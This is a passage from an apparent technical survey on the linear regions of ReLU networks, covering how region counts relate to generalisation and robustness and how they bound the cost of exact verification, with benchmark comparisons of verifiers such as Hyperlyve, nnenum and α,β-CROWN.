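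Piwek and colleagues trained a network on 300 two-dimensional points from each of two classes. Ordinary training produced 491 boundary pieces and 99.65% test accuracy. Adversarial training, which includes inputs altered to fool the network, produced 254 pieces and 100% accuracy. They report that the number of boundary pieces was largely independent of the total number of regions during training. Networks with fewer boundary pieces tended to be more robust. Adding random noise to the training inputs also reduced the number of boundary pieces.

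The evidence that region structure predicts generalisation is weaker than the evidence that it predicts robustness. The two accuracies in the example differ by only 0.35 percentage points, and adversarial training changes more than the number of boundary pieces. Piwek and colleagues acknowledge that their count ignores the length of the pieces and how they fit together. A boundary with many tiny bends would have a high count but could still lie almost exactly where the best boundary does.

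### The linear mapping number

Neighbouring regions often have almost the same affine function, and a plain count treats them as fully distinct. The linear mapping number, which de Mello Koch and Ghosh describe, avoids this by asking how many different linear relationships a sample of inputs reveals. It starts with a matrix that has one row and one column per input. An entry is close to 1 if the network relates the two inputs almost linearly and close to 0 if it does not. Dividing the absolute eigenvalues of this matrix by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the linear mapping number is

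2^S, where S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose the inputs fall into four groups of equal size, and the matrix has entries of 1 within groups and 0 between them. The matrix then has four non-zero eigenvalues, each 1/4 of the total, and the linear mapping number is 4. If there are instead two groups, containing 90% and 10% of the inputs, the linear mapping number is only about 1.4. The measure therefore gives little weight to regions that contain few inputs. It also works for networks with smooth activation functions.

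Citing earlier work, de Mello Koch and Ghosh state that the linear mapping number keeps falling after the training loss has levelled off, while grokking networks begin to generalise. The timing fits the idea that generalising networks use fewer distinct linear functions, but it does not show that the number can rank different networks by their generalisation gap.

### The argument from random labels

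A network trained on random labels can reach 100% training accuracy, but with ten equally common classes it will classify only about 10% of new examples correctly. Hanin and Rolnick's networks gained only slightly more regions when they had more random labels to memorise. A network that generalises and one that memorises can therefore have nearly the same region count, even though their gaps between training and test accuracy differ by almost 90 percentage points. Any guarantee based on the count alone would have to allow for the memorising network's gap, so it would be too loose to be of much use for the network that generalises.

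The argument is weaker against a correlation between region count and generalisation. If memorising always added a few regions, the count could still distinguish two networks of the same size. The VGG8 results contradict this premise near the data, where noisy labels lowered the density of regions.

The best defence of regions is that a total count mostly describes parts of the input space that contain no data. Novak and colleagues illustrate this with the functions x³ sin(x) and x. The first looks far more complicated over the whole line, but it is almost constant between −0.01 and 0.01.

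A trained MNIST network showed a similar contrast. Along ellipses through three training images, the density of transitions between regions dropped sharply near each image. Between the images, it was lower when all three showed the same digit than when they showed different digits. Along random ellipses far from the data, it was roughly uniform. Two networks could therefore have the same total number of regions but very different densities around realistic images, as the pairs trained on true and random labels did.

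Counting only the regions near the data does not fully answer the objection. Gamba and colleagues used the same kind of path as Novak and colleagues, and density still failed in the double-descent test. Local complexity can also fall late in training on random labels.

The reply would be stronger with a measure that weights each boundary by how much the gradient changes there. A thousand boundaries that each change a slope by 0.001 would count as much as one boundary that changes it by 1. Novak and colleagues describe such a measure but counted transitions instead, partly because the weighted version takes much more computation. Gamba and colleagues likewise suggest giving redundant regions less weight. The double-descent networks would be a good test, since a successful measure would have to fall beyond width 16, where the plain count keeps rising.

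## How does the number of regions bound the cost of exact verification?

Given enough time, an exact (or complete) verifier either proves a property or finds a counterexample. If it works region by region, its running time is at most the number of regions that meet the input set times the time needed to find and check one region. This is only an upper limit, because some verifiers can settle many regions with a single calculation.

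### Checking one region

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, state the verification problem using two polytopes, which are bounded sets described by linear inequalities. One polytope, P, contains the inputs under study, and the other contains the permitted outputs. The property holds if the network f sends every point of P to a permitted output. A verifier can check each output inequality separately. For example, a classifier still labels an image "3" if no other class scores higher, which gives one inequality for each other class.

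Take one such inequality, v·f(x) ≤ t. Inside a region, f(x) = Ax + c for a known matrix A and vector c, so the verifier solves the linear program

maximise v·(Ax + c) over all x in P that satisfy the region's inequalities.

If the maximum is at most t, the property holds throughout that part of P. Otherwise the maximising x is a counterexample.

The earlier hexagon network, with the fourth neuron as its output, is a small example. Let P be the square where x and y both lie between −0.9 and 0.9, and let the property be that the output is at most 1. Six of the network's 13 regions meet the square. The output is zero in five of them and −x − y − 1 in the sixth, where it reaches its maximum of 0.8 at the corner (−0.9, −0.9), so the property holds. If the limit were 0.5 instead of 1, that corner would be a counterexample.

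If P lies inside a single region, one linear program per output inequality is enough. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, use this idea to guarantee a safe distance around an input without solving any linear program. They take the smaller of the distance to the region's nearest wall and the distance at which the region's affine function would change the predicted class. This guaranteed distance can be much smaller than the true safe distance. In the hexagon network, the point (0.2, 0.2) is 0.2 from the nearest wall, but the output stays at zero up to a distance of 0.99.

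### The bound on the total cost

Suppose the network has N hidden neurons, R regions meet P, and the property consists of k inequalities. The tree search described earlier solves two linear programs for each neuron on each piece of P. Pieces can split but never merge or disappear, so there are never more than R of them. Finding the regions therefore takes at most 2NR linear programs, and checking them takes kR more:

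number of linear programs ≤ R × (2N + k).

For the hexagon network and the square, the bound is 6 × (8 + 1) = 54 linear programs, and the search uses 30. Each linear program has d variables and takes polynomial time to solve, so R is the only factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Methods that move from region to region have a bound of the same form, because they test each neuron's inequality in every region they visit. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) replaces these tests with a convex hull algorithm that finds all the walls and corners of a region together. The paper bounds the computation for a region with m inequalities by a multiple of m^⌊d/2⌋, where d is the number of inputs. The exponent is 2 for five inputs but 392 for a 784-pixel image, so the method suits networks with few inputs.

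A region-by-region verifier has to visit all R regions only if the property holds; otherwise it can stop at the first counterexample. Ferlez and Shoukry saw this effect when they tested whether random controllers keep a system's state inside a given set. Every set failed the test, and the runs were generally much faster than their tests of random output limits, despite involving twice as many inequalities.

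### Moving from region to region

One family of verifiers moves from each region to its neighbours. To avoid testing neighbours outside P, Xu and colleagues first find which neurons' hyperplanes cut through P. In deeper layers, they repeat this screening inside each region of the previous layer. If T hyperplanes of a one-layer network cut through P, the search tests at most 2^T patterns, however many neurons the layer has. One of their example networks has 20 neurons, two inputs and 91 regions in the square from −1 to 1, but only eight of those regions intersect the smaller box they search.

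The input set can also shrink during the search. Xu and colleagues look for the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction by solving a convex problem in each region. Whenever they find a closer counterexample, they restrict the rest of the search to a smaller cube around the original input. The number of regions they visit therefore depends partly on how early they find a close counterexample.

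### Splitting the reachable set

A second family of verifiers computes the exact set of outputs that P can produce. Many use star sets, which store a polytope and an affine map that gives the neurons' current values. A layer's weights and biases change only the map. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes how such methods go through the network layer by layer and split a set in two whenever a neuron could be on or off. The exact method keeps all the resulting stars, while an approximate version keeps a single larger star that contains every reachable output. Bak and colleagues' tool nnenum builds on the exact method.

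After the last hidden layer, each full-dimensional star corresponds to one region that meets P. The star's inequalities describe the part of the region inside P, and its map is the network's affine function there. There are therefore R final stars, apart from any degenerate ones on the boundaries.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses two neurons to illustrate how the number of pieces grows. A set that covers all four combinations of signs becomes four pieces. One is unchanged, two are flattened to line segments and one shrinks to a point. The survey concludes that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons in each layer. This is the worst case, and it requires many inputs.

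Once a verifier has the exact output set, it can check further properties with little extra computation. The method in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) computes all the reachable sets before comparing them with the unsafe outputs, so two properties with the same input set can share the results.

### Splitting on neurons

A third family of methods treats each neuron as a choice between on and off. The solver in *Reluplex* (2017) extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then tries to repair the mismatch. It may have to split some neurons into separate on and off cases to guarantee that it finishes, but often it doesn't need to.

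Mixed-integer programs, such as the one Serra and colleagues use to count regions, give each neuron a binary variable for its state. Each feasible assignment of all these variables corresponds either to a region that meets P or to a pattern that occurs only on a boundary.

The solver rarely has to try every assignment. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum lies between −α and β, with α and β positive. If its binary variable can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe a triangle with corners (−α, 0), (0, 0) and (β, β), which contains the ReLU's graph. The solver can then bound the network's output over all settings of the undecided neurons at once, and discard a whole branch if the bound is enough to prove the property there.

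*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives an example with two neurons, zᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − 3/4), where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. The network has four linear regions on this square, and the property to verify is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/2. The triangle relaxation gives zᵢ ≤ xᵢ/4 ≤ 1/4 for each neuron, which proves the property without any splitting. The same argument proves z₁ + … + z₂₀ ≤ 5 for 20 such neurons with 20 inputs, again without splitting, even though that network has 1,048,576 regions on the cube.

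The search can also produce more branches than there are regions. If the solver fixes a neuron in a late layer before the earlier ones, the triangle relaxations of the earlier neurons may allow combinations of neuron values that no input produces, so the solver may keep splitting a branch that contains no region. Fixing the neurons layer by layer avoids this, because every weighted sum is then an exact affine function of the input. The bound R × (2N + k) applies when neurons are fixed in this order.

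### Unstable neurons and the ceiling of 2^u

An unstable neuron is on for some inputs in P and off for others. If u neurons are unstable, at most 2^u regions meet P, as in Zhu and colleagues' bound for small balls. All four neurons of the hexagon network are unstable on the square from −0.9 to 0.9, so the bound is 16, while the actual count is six. If x and y can be at most 0.4, the third neuron is always off, so the bound drops to eight. The actual count drops to five.

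The gap between the ceiling and the true count depends on the input dimension. If a single layer has 30 unstable neurons, the ceiling is about 1.07 billion. With five inputs, 30 hyperplanes make at most 174,437 regions. With 784 inputs, all 1.07 billion patterns can occur. The ceiling can therefore be realistic for an image classifier but far too high for a controller with a few inputs.

Verifiers usually estimate the range of each neuron's weighted sum. A loose estimate can make a stable neuron look unstable, which doubles the calculated upper bound but leaves the number of regions unchanged.

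### When the cost is polynomial

Ferlez and Shoukry prove that, for two architectures with a fixed number of inputs, the computation needed for exact verification is polynomial in the number of neurons.

A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons has at most on the order of N^d/d! regions. Ferlez and Shoukry use a known algorithm to list these regions in polynomial time, then solve a linear program in each region for every output inequality. Their result depends on both the bound and the listing algorithm, which has to find the regions among the 2^N possible activation patterns.

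A two-level lattice network puts affine functions into groups, takes the minimum within each group and outputs the largest of these minima. Its output can switch from one affine function to another only where the two are equal, which is on a hyperplane. With n affine functions there are up to n(n − 1)/2 of these hyperplanes. They divide the input space into cells, and within each cell the order of the functions by value is fixed. Ferlez and Shoukry tested random lattice networks with two inputs, where the hyperplanes are lines, and 8 to 64 affine functions. The largest networks have 2,016 lines and at most about two million cells. The time to list the cells grew almost exactly in proportion to their number.

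The result concerns a network's size, not the complexity of its function. The earlier tent network computes 1,024 different affine functions with 20 neurons, and a lattice network for the same function would need to store all 1,024. Verification would be polynomial in the size of the lattice network, which is much larger than the tent network.

For ordinary deep networks, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that listing the regions and checking each one takes time

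n^(Ld) × (a polynomial in the length of the input),

where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. The first factor is the layer-by-layer upper bound on the number of regions. The cost is therefore polynomial if both d and L are fixed, but the exponent can be large. With five inputs and six hidden layers, Ld is 30.

Froese and colleagues also prove that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Even with one hidden layer, the exponent must grow in proportion to d. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. They build a network with k inputs, one per colour, whose maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a group exists and at least 1 lower if it does not. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can find these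 groups with an exponent that grows more slowly than k.

Deciding whether a network can produce a positive output is also NP-hard when the number of layers is unlimited, even with a single input neuron. Folding suggests why, since k layers of two neurons each can make 2^k linear pieces, enough for one piece per assignment of k true-or-false variables.

### Typical counts do not guarantee easy proofs

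Random networks have far fewer regions than the maximum, which raises the question of whether only specially constructed networks are hard to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this by adding a little Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1/2,048, to every weight and bias of a network that an adversary has chosen. Soltanalian proves that no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every such network, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

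The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer and four neurons per clause, plus one inactive neuron. The network's maximum output on the unit cube is one third of the largest number of clauses that can hold at the same time. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all hold from formulas in which at most 90% can. The maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. On average, the noise changes the output by at most about 0.009m, and larger changes become exponentially unlikely as m grows.

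This is consistent with Ferlez and Shoukry's result, because the number of inputs grows with the formula. The average-case estimate N^d/d! is polynomial in N only if d is fixed. Soltanalian's theorem does not establish whether typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### A network that helps aircraft avoid collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 neural networks approximate a large table that converts sensor measurements into advice on turning, and they are a standard test for verifiers. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 300 hidden neurons in total. The possible region counts for one of these networks differ enormously:

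| Quantity | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable patterns, 2³⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | Every on/off combination, possible or not |
| Layer-by-layer upper bound | 1.8 × 10³⁸ | Whole input space, any weights |
| Average-case estimate, 300⁵/5! | 2 × 10¹⁰ | Whole input space, random weights |
| Exact count in 2026 | 39,835 | A bounded input domain, trained weights |

Yarbrough and colleagues took the network from a competition for neural network verifiers and counted its regions exactly within a bounded domain. They do not state the limits of that domain or which of the 45 networks they used.

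The last two numbers, 2 × 10¹⁰ and 39,835, are therefore not directly comparable. If regions were spread evenly over a box, a box inside it with sides one fourteenth as long would contain about one in 540,000 of them, which is enough to account for the whole difference. Training may also have changed the count, and the estimate rests on a heuristic argument for random networks.

A verifier that checks a thousand regions per second would need about 40 seconds for 39,835 regions and about 230 days for 2 × 10¹⁰.

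Yarbrough and colleagues' counts for other networks also differ from the average-case estimate, but not always in the same direction. The Stanford Bunny network represents a three-dimensional shape, and the others come from control problems.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Estimate N^d/d! | Regions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 566,048 | 280,217 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 18,432 | 31,168 |
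| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 39,835 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 734 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,370,164 |

The estimate is within a factor of about two with two or three inputs, but billions of times too high with eight, as one would expect if the domain covers only a small part of the input space.

The ACAS Xu properties have different input sets, so the computation needed to verify the same network can vary too. The exact star-set method in *NNV* (2020) settled properties 3 and 4 for all 45 networks, proving each property for 42 and finding violations in the other three. The approximate method, which avoids splitting, proved property 3 for only 29 networks and property 4 for 32. For property 2, an exact star-set analysis in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) ran out of time on three networks.

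### Proofs with a certificate for each pattern

A verifier's answer is only as reliable as its software, and most solvers use rounded arithmetic. Gokavarapu proposes that verifiers also output certificates, which a simple program can check with exact fractions.

One kind of certificate proves that a set of linear inequalities has no solution by giving non-negative multipliers that make their weighted sum false. For example, with every multiplier equal to 1, z₁ ≤ 1/8, z₂ ≤ 1/8 and −z₁ − z₂ ≤ −1/3 add up to 0 ≤ −1/12. A second kind uses multipliers to derive a new inequality from existing ones, so it can prove that the output stays below its limit throughout a region. A certificate of this second kind exists for every linear inequality that holds throughout a non-empty region.

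Gokavarapu proves that a certificate of the first kind needs at most D + 1 non-zero multipliers, where D is the number of variables in the system, including the values of the hidden neurons. Within one region, every hidden neuron is an affine function of the input, so a certificate of the second kind needs only the d input coordinates as variables and at most d non-zero multipliers. With 39,835 regions and five inputs, the certificates contain at most about 200,000 fractions per output inequality.

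A complete proof must also show that the list of regions covers all of P. A tree of splits can do this, because every input satisfies either z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 for each neuron. Each branch must end in a region with a certificate for the property or in an empty set with a certificate that it has no solution. For the hexagon network on the square, the tree ends in six regions and seven empty sets. In general, a tree that splits on the neurons in order needs at most R × (N + k) certificates. For the ACAS Xu count, up to 12 million of these certificates would each prove that a particular neuron cannot switch in a particular piece.

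Gokavarapu's examples have at most two neurons and use the triangle constraints instead of listing patterns, so a single short certificate can cover several regions.

### Counting is as hard as proving

The bound R × (2N + k) is a useful forecast only if R is known in advance. Exact counting is #P-hard, and the methods that can count the regions of a deep network usually do so by finding each one. A program that counts this way could also solve the linear programs for the property as it finds each region.

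Yarbrough and colleagues study how hard it is to decide whether a network's output is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else in a given domain. This problem is coNP-complete if the input is only the network and the domain. If the input also lists the corners of every region, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by evaluating the network at each corner.

Counting regions is at least as hard as verification in the worst case. It can also take longer in practice, because a verifier can stop at a counterexample or discard many regions with one bound, while an exact count must include every region.

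A verifier can still get rough bounds on R before it starts. If u neurons look unstable, R is at most 2^u, and it is at least the number of different activation patterns found in a random sample of inputs. These bounds can be far apart. The ACAS Xu network has 39,835 regions, so at least 16 of its neurons are unstable in the domain. If 40 were unstable, the upper bound would be about 1.1 trillion.

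## When does enumerating regions beat other exact verifiers?

Enumeration has beaten the leading exact verifiers on some control problems that have two to ten inputs and a property involving the network's gradient. For image classifiers with thousands of inputs, the leading verifiers bound the output over many regions at once and split the problem only where the bound is too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that tools of this kind performed best in the field's annual contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

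### Bounding many regions at once

Bound propagation replaces each unstable neuron with two straight lines, one above the ReLU and one below it. If the neuron's weighted sum z lies between −a and b, with a and b positive, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ b(z + a)/(a + b)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. Starting from the output, the verifier substitutes these lines for the neurons, layer by layer. It uses the upper line where a neuron raises the output and the lower line where it reduces it. The result is an affine function of the input that is never below the network's output. Its maximum over a box is easy to find without a linear program, because each input coordinate simply takes whichever end of its range gives the larger value. A single pass covers every region in the box.

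The bound depends on the choice of slopes. For example, the network x − 2 max(0, x) computes −|x|, which is never above zero. With slope α, the upper bound is (1 − 2α)x. On the interval from −1 to 1, the bound reaches 1 if α is 0 or 1, but it is zero everywhere if α = 1/2. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent and runs many of these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

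If the bound is still too high, branch and bound splits the problem, for example by fixing an unstable neuron as on in one branch and off in the other, and bounds each branch separately. In the "on" branch, z is never negative, so adding βz to the upper bound keeps it valid there for any β ≥ 0. A well-chosen β lowers the bound's maximum over the whole box, which lets the verifier use the split without solving a linear program.

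The number of branches may depend little on the number of regions. For example, suppose a network has 20 inputs between −1 and 1 and two identical neurons for each input, and outputs the sum of max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, xᵢ) over all inputs. The output is always zero, but the input cube contains 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 activation regions. Bound propagation relaxes the two neurons in each pair separately, so its best upper bound is 1/2 for each pair and 10 for the output. It can therefore prove that the output is at most 10 without branching.

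Fixing the first neuron of a pair removes that pair's 1/2. Proving a limit of 9 therefore takes four branches, a limit of 5 takes 1,024, and a limit of 0 takes all 1,048,576. The network, its regions and its 40 unstable neurons are the same in all three cases, so a verifier that checks one region at a time would visit 1,048,576 regions for each limit.

### Proofs of stability

Yarbrough and colleagues built Hyperlyve to prove that a system, such as a pendulum with a neural network controller, always settles at a resting point. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path the system can take. In Hyperlyve, V is a ReLU network. If the system in state x moves with velocity f(x), V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x), which the verifier must prove is negative.

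Bounds on such a product can be very loose. For example, let V(x) = |x| and f(x) = −x on the interval from −1 to 1. The true rate is −|x|, but the slope of V and the velocity both range from −1 to 1, so bounding them separately shows only that the rate is at most 1. Enumeration avoids this because the slope is constant in each of V's two regions, so the rate is −x where x is positive and x where x is negative.

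The same is true with more variables. For the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y, in a region where V = 2x + 3y, V changes at the rate −2x + 2xy − 3y, which no longer involves the network. Hyperlyve then has to bound only f over the region. It uses branch and bound with the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so it combines the two approaches. It also solves linear programs to tighten the bounds, because the library works with boxes and most regions are not boxes.

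The rate is zero at the resting point, and rounding errors make it impossible to exclude only that point. Hyperlyve therefore excludes a cube that extends 10⁻⁶ from the resting point in each direction. Three earlier methods exclude areas with radii between about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹.

### A parallel search, layer by layer

Hyperlyve works layer by layer, like the search of Xu and colleagues. It can pass each first-layer region it finds to a free processor core, which looks for the second-layer regions inside and passes those on in turn. Two first-layer regions never share a second-layer region, so the cores do not duplicate work or need a shared list of visited regions.

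Within each of these regions, the search moves through walls. A small linear program finds the largest ball that fits on the far side of a wall, to confirm that a full-dimensional region exists there. The convex hull algorithm then finds that region's walls and corners. For R regions, L hidden layers, d inputs and m inequalities per region, the total time is at most of order

L × R × m^⌊d/2⌋ + R × T,

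where T is the time needed to check the property in one region. The factor L covers the worst case, in which the first layer creates all R regions and every later layer has to process them again. For nonlinear f, T has no fixed limit, because branch and bound may need any number of splits.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with Vincent and Schwager's RPM method and Gaines and Bi's Relucent library. The table gives the time in seconds each took to list all regions in a bounded domain, with a one-hour limit.

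| Network | Inputs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 1 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 77.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

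On the largest network, Hyperlyve found about 6,800 regions per second. On the ACAS Xu network, it was about 150 times as fast as Relucent and 44 times as fast as RPM. It had no advantage over RPM on the two smallest counts, where a fixed overhead of a few seconds seems to account for most of its time. The tests ran on a 64-core processor, so part of the speed-up on large networks probably comes from using all the cores well.

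### Comparison with branch and bound

It matters more whether listing the regions first is faster than verifying the whole domain directly. Yarbrough and colleagues gave the same stability problems to α,β-CROWN and to Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The epidemic models describe how an infection spreads between connected groups, with one input per group. Times are in seconds, again with a one-hour limit.

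| System | Inputs | Regions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 37 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 10,868 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | 3,010 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model | 4 | 167 | 15.5 | over 3,600 | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 46 | 139.7 | over 3,600 | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 256 | 21.8 | over 3,600 | 3.4 |
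| Epidemic models | 7 to 10 | 107 to 184 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 3.2 to 3.3 |

Hyperlyve's times include both the enumeration and the proof. Its advantage is largest on the epidemic models with seven to ten inputs, where it took about three seconds and the other two verifiers ran out of time. Vibecheck was faster on the Lorenz system, a standard nonlinear system with three variables.

The epidemic networks suit enumeration because they have only 24 hidden neurons and at most a few hundred regions. The design of V also reduces the number of regions. V has its minimum at the resting point, and an affine function on a region has its minimum at a corner, so the resting point must be a corner. Hyperlyve ensures this by setting all first-layer biases to zero, which makes every first-layer hyperplane pass through the resting point. The layer then has far fewer regions than it would with generic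 biases.

Enumeration also helps when V is wrong. Early in training, all three tools found a first counterexample within about three seconds. Late in training, when few violations remain, Hyperlyve found one for the robot arm in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes and Vibecheck found none within the hour. Hyperlyve can also search the remaining regions and return a counterexample from each faulty one, which gives the next round of training more to correct. For an early Lorenz network, it returned 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

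Such problems do not always favour enumeration. One stability benchmark from the competition concerns a simulated quadrotor with six inputs, whose motion is itself modelled by a ReLU network. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 80 problems, with an average time limit of less than half a minute. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and trained its networks with a method that uses branch and bound, just as Yarbrough and colleagues trained theirs with Hyperlyve. Each set of networks may therefore favour the verifier that helped produce it.

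### Enumerating only part of the input space

Some properties require checking only the regions that meet a particular surface. A barrier certificate is a function h that proves a system can never reach an unsafe state. It must satisfy h ≥ 0 at every possible starting state and h < 0 at every unsafe one, and the system must never cross from h ≥ 0 to h < 0. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that when h is a ReLU network and the system moves with velocity f(x), then under mild conditions the system never crosses if and only if ∇h·f(x) ≥ 0 at every point of the surface h = 0 in each region that contains a full-dimensional piece of that surface. As in the stability proofs, ∇h is constant within a region.

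The search starts with two points on opposite sides of the surface and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it can identify a region that the surface crosses. It then moves to neighboring regions only through walls that the surface also meets. It finds every region the surface crosses if the surface is connected, which the method assumes. The search can skip many regions, because in random networks the number of flat pieces in such a surface grows more slowly with network size than the number of regions.

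Ren and colleagues proved or refuted all 24 certificates they tested. An earlier method, which has to check every combination of regions that meet along the surface, could verify only five. Ten regions that share a point have 1,023 such combinations. The number of inputs still limits the new method. A network with two inputs and two layers of 96 neurons took 13 minutes, but one with six inputs and a single layer of 20 neurons took five and a half hours.

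For robustness, the search can instead work outward from a single image. GeoCert, a 2019 method by Jordan and colleagues, visits regions in order of their distance from the image until it finds the nearest change of class or reaches the required radius. In *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020) add the layer-by-layer structure in LayerCert, which finds the nearest first-layer regions and searches inside them for second-layer regions. They prove that, under certain conditions, LayerCert solves no more convex programs than GeoCert, and that each program has no more constraints than the corresponding one in GeoCert.

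The layers also make bounds more useful. If a bound shows that the class doesn't change within a first-layer region, LayerCert discards that region and all the regions nested inside it. A bound from CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, can also rule out half of the input space before the search begins.

Lim and colleagues tested GeoCert and LayerCert on networks that distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST images. With three layers of 20 neurons, GeoCert solved an average of 3,298 linear programs per image and took 212 seconds. LayerCert without bounds solved 1,618 and took 63 seconds, and with both kinds of bounds it solved 613 and took 23 seconds. These networks have 784 inputs, so a local search can work with many inputs if the network is small. But with three layers of 50 neurons, every method exceeded the half-hour limit on at least one image. Lim and colleagues left a detailed comparison with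 branch and bound to future work.

### Image classifiers

Listing regions becomes infeasible when an image classifier has many unstable neurons. A hundred of them in the first layer can create about 10³⁰ regions, and listing these would take Hyperlyve about 6 × 10¹⁸ years at the rate it achieved on its largest network.

The star-set tool nnenum, mentioned earlier, was the competition entrant closest to a region enumerator, although it tries coarser approximations before it splits sets exactly. The table shows how many problems nnenum and α,β-CROWN each solved, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

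| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | α,β-CROWN | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 32 | 32 | 14 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 400 to 800 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Objects seen by a moving camera | 5,376 | 100 | 99 | 52 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | did not enter |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | did not enter |
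| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The VGG-16 network has 138 million parameters. Some of its 18 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow small changes to every pixel, so the result does not mean the network is robust to large changes. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the benchmark organisers left out images for which plain CROWN could already prove the property. α,β-CROWN would therefore solve a larger share of ordinary test images than the table suggests.

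Hardware accounts for some of the difference, since α,β-CROWN used a GPU and nnenum did not. But nnenum's times also vary much more from problem to problem, as expected if they depend on how often it has to split. On the first 45 ACAS Xu problems, nnenum took between 1 and 78 seconds, while PyRAT, another GPU tool that combines bounds with branch and bound, took between 1.1 and 2.8.

### What predicts solving time?

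The evidence on predictors is indirect, because neither Ladner and colleagues nor Yarbrough and colleagues report region counts, unstable neurons and the looseness of bounds for the same problems. But it suggests that looseness matters most for branch and bound, and that a region count alone is a poor predictor.

α,β-CROWN took 33 seconds on the Lorenz network, which has about 10,900 regions, but failed within an hour on epidemic networks with fewer than 200. It also took six times as long on the epidemic model with 46 regions as on the one with 256. The region counts and the times may come from different training runs of the same architecture, so small differences mean little, but the contrast with the Lorenz network is too large to explain this way.

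Even for Hyperlyve, the region count only partly predicts the running time. The robot arm has fewer than a third as many regions as the Lorenz system but took 12 times as long. Listing the regions of a similar Lorenz network took under five seconds, so most of the robot arm's 143 seconds probably went into bounding its complicated equations of motion within each region.

The number of unstable neurons is more relevant to branch and bound, since only unstable neurons need a relaxation or a split. A benchmark called ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function. One way to do this uses the identity

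z = c + max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z).

ReluSplitter can replace an always-on neuron, which outputs z, with two new neurons that switch at z = c. Both are unstable if c lies inside the range of z. The number of distinct affine functions stays the same, so any increase in difficulty must come from how the network represents them. But the change adds unstable neurons, adds activation regions and loosens the bounds, so ReluSplitter cannot separate these three explanations. The example with 20 pairs of neurons does separate them, because the number of branches rises from one to over a million as the limit falls from 10 to 0, while the numbers of unstable neurons and regions stay the same.

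The competition results support this. PyRAT proved 118 properties of malware classifiers that have about 4,000 inputs and up to 1.5 million parameters, but none of the 68 true stability properties of the quadrotor network, which has six inputs and 275 parameters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that uses bound propagation without splitting, proved 120 of the malware properties, so the bounds for those large networks were evidently tight enough to make splitting almost unnecessary.

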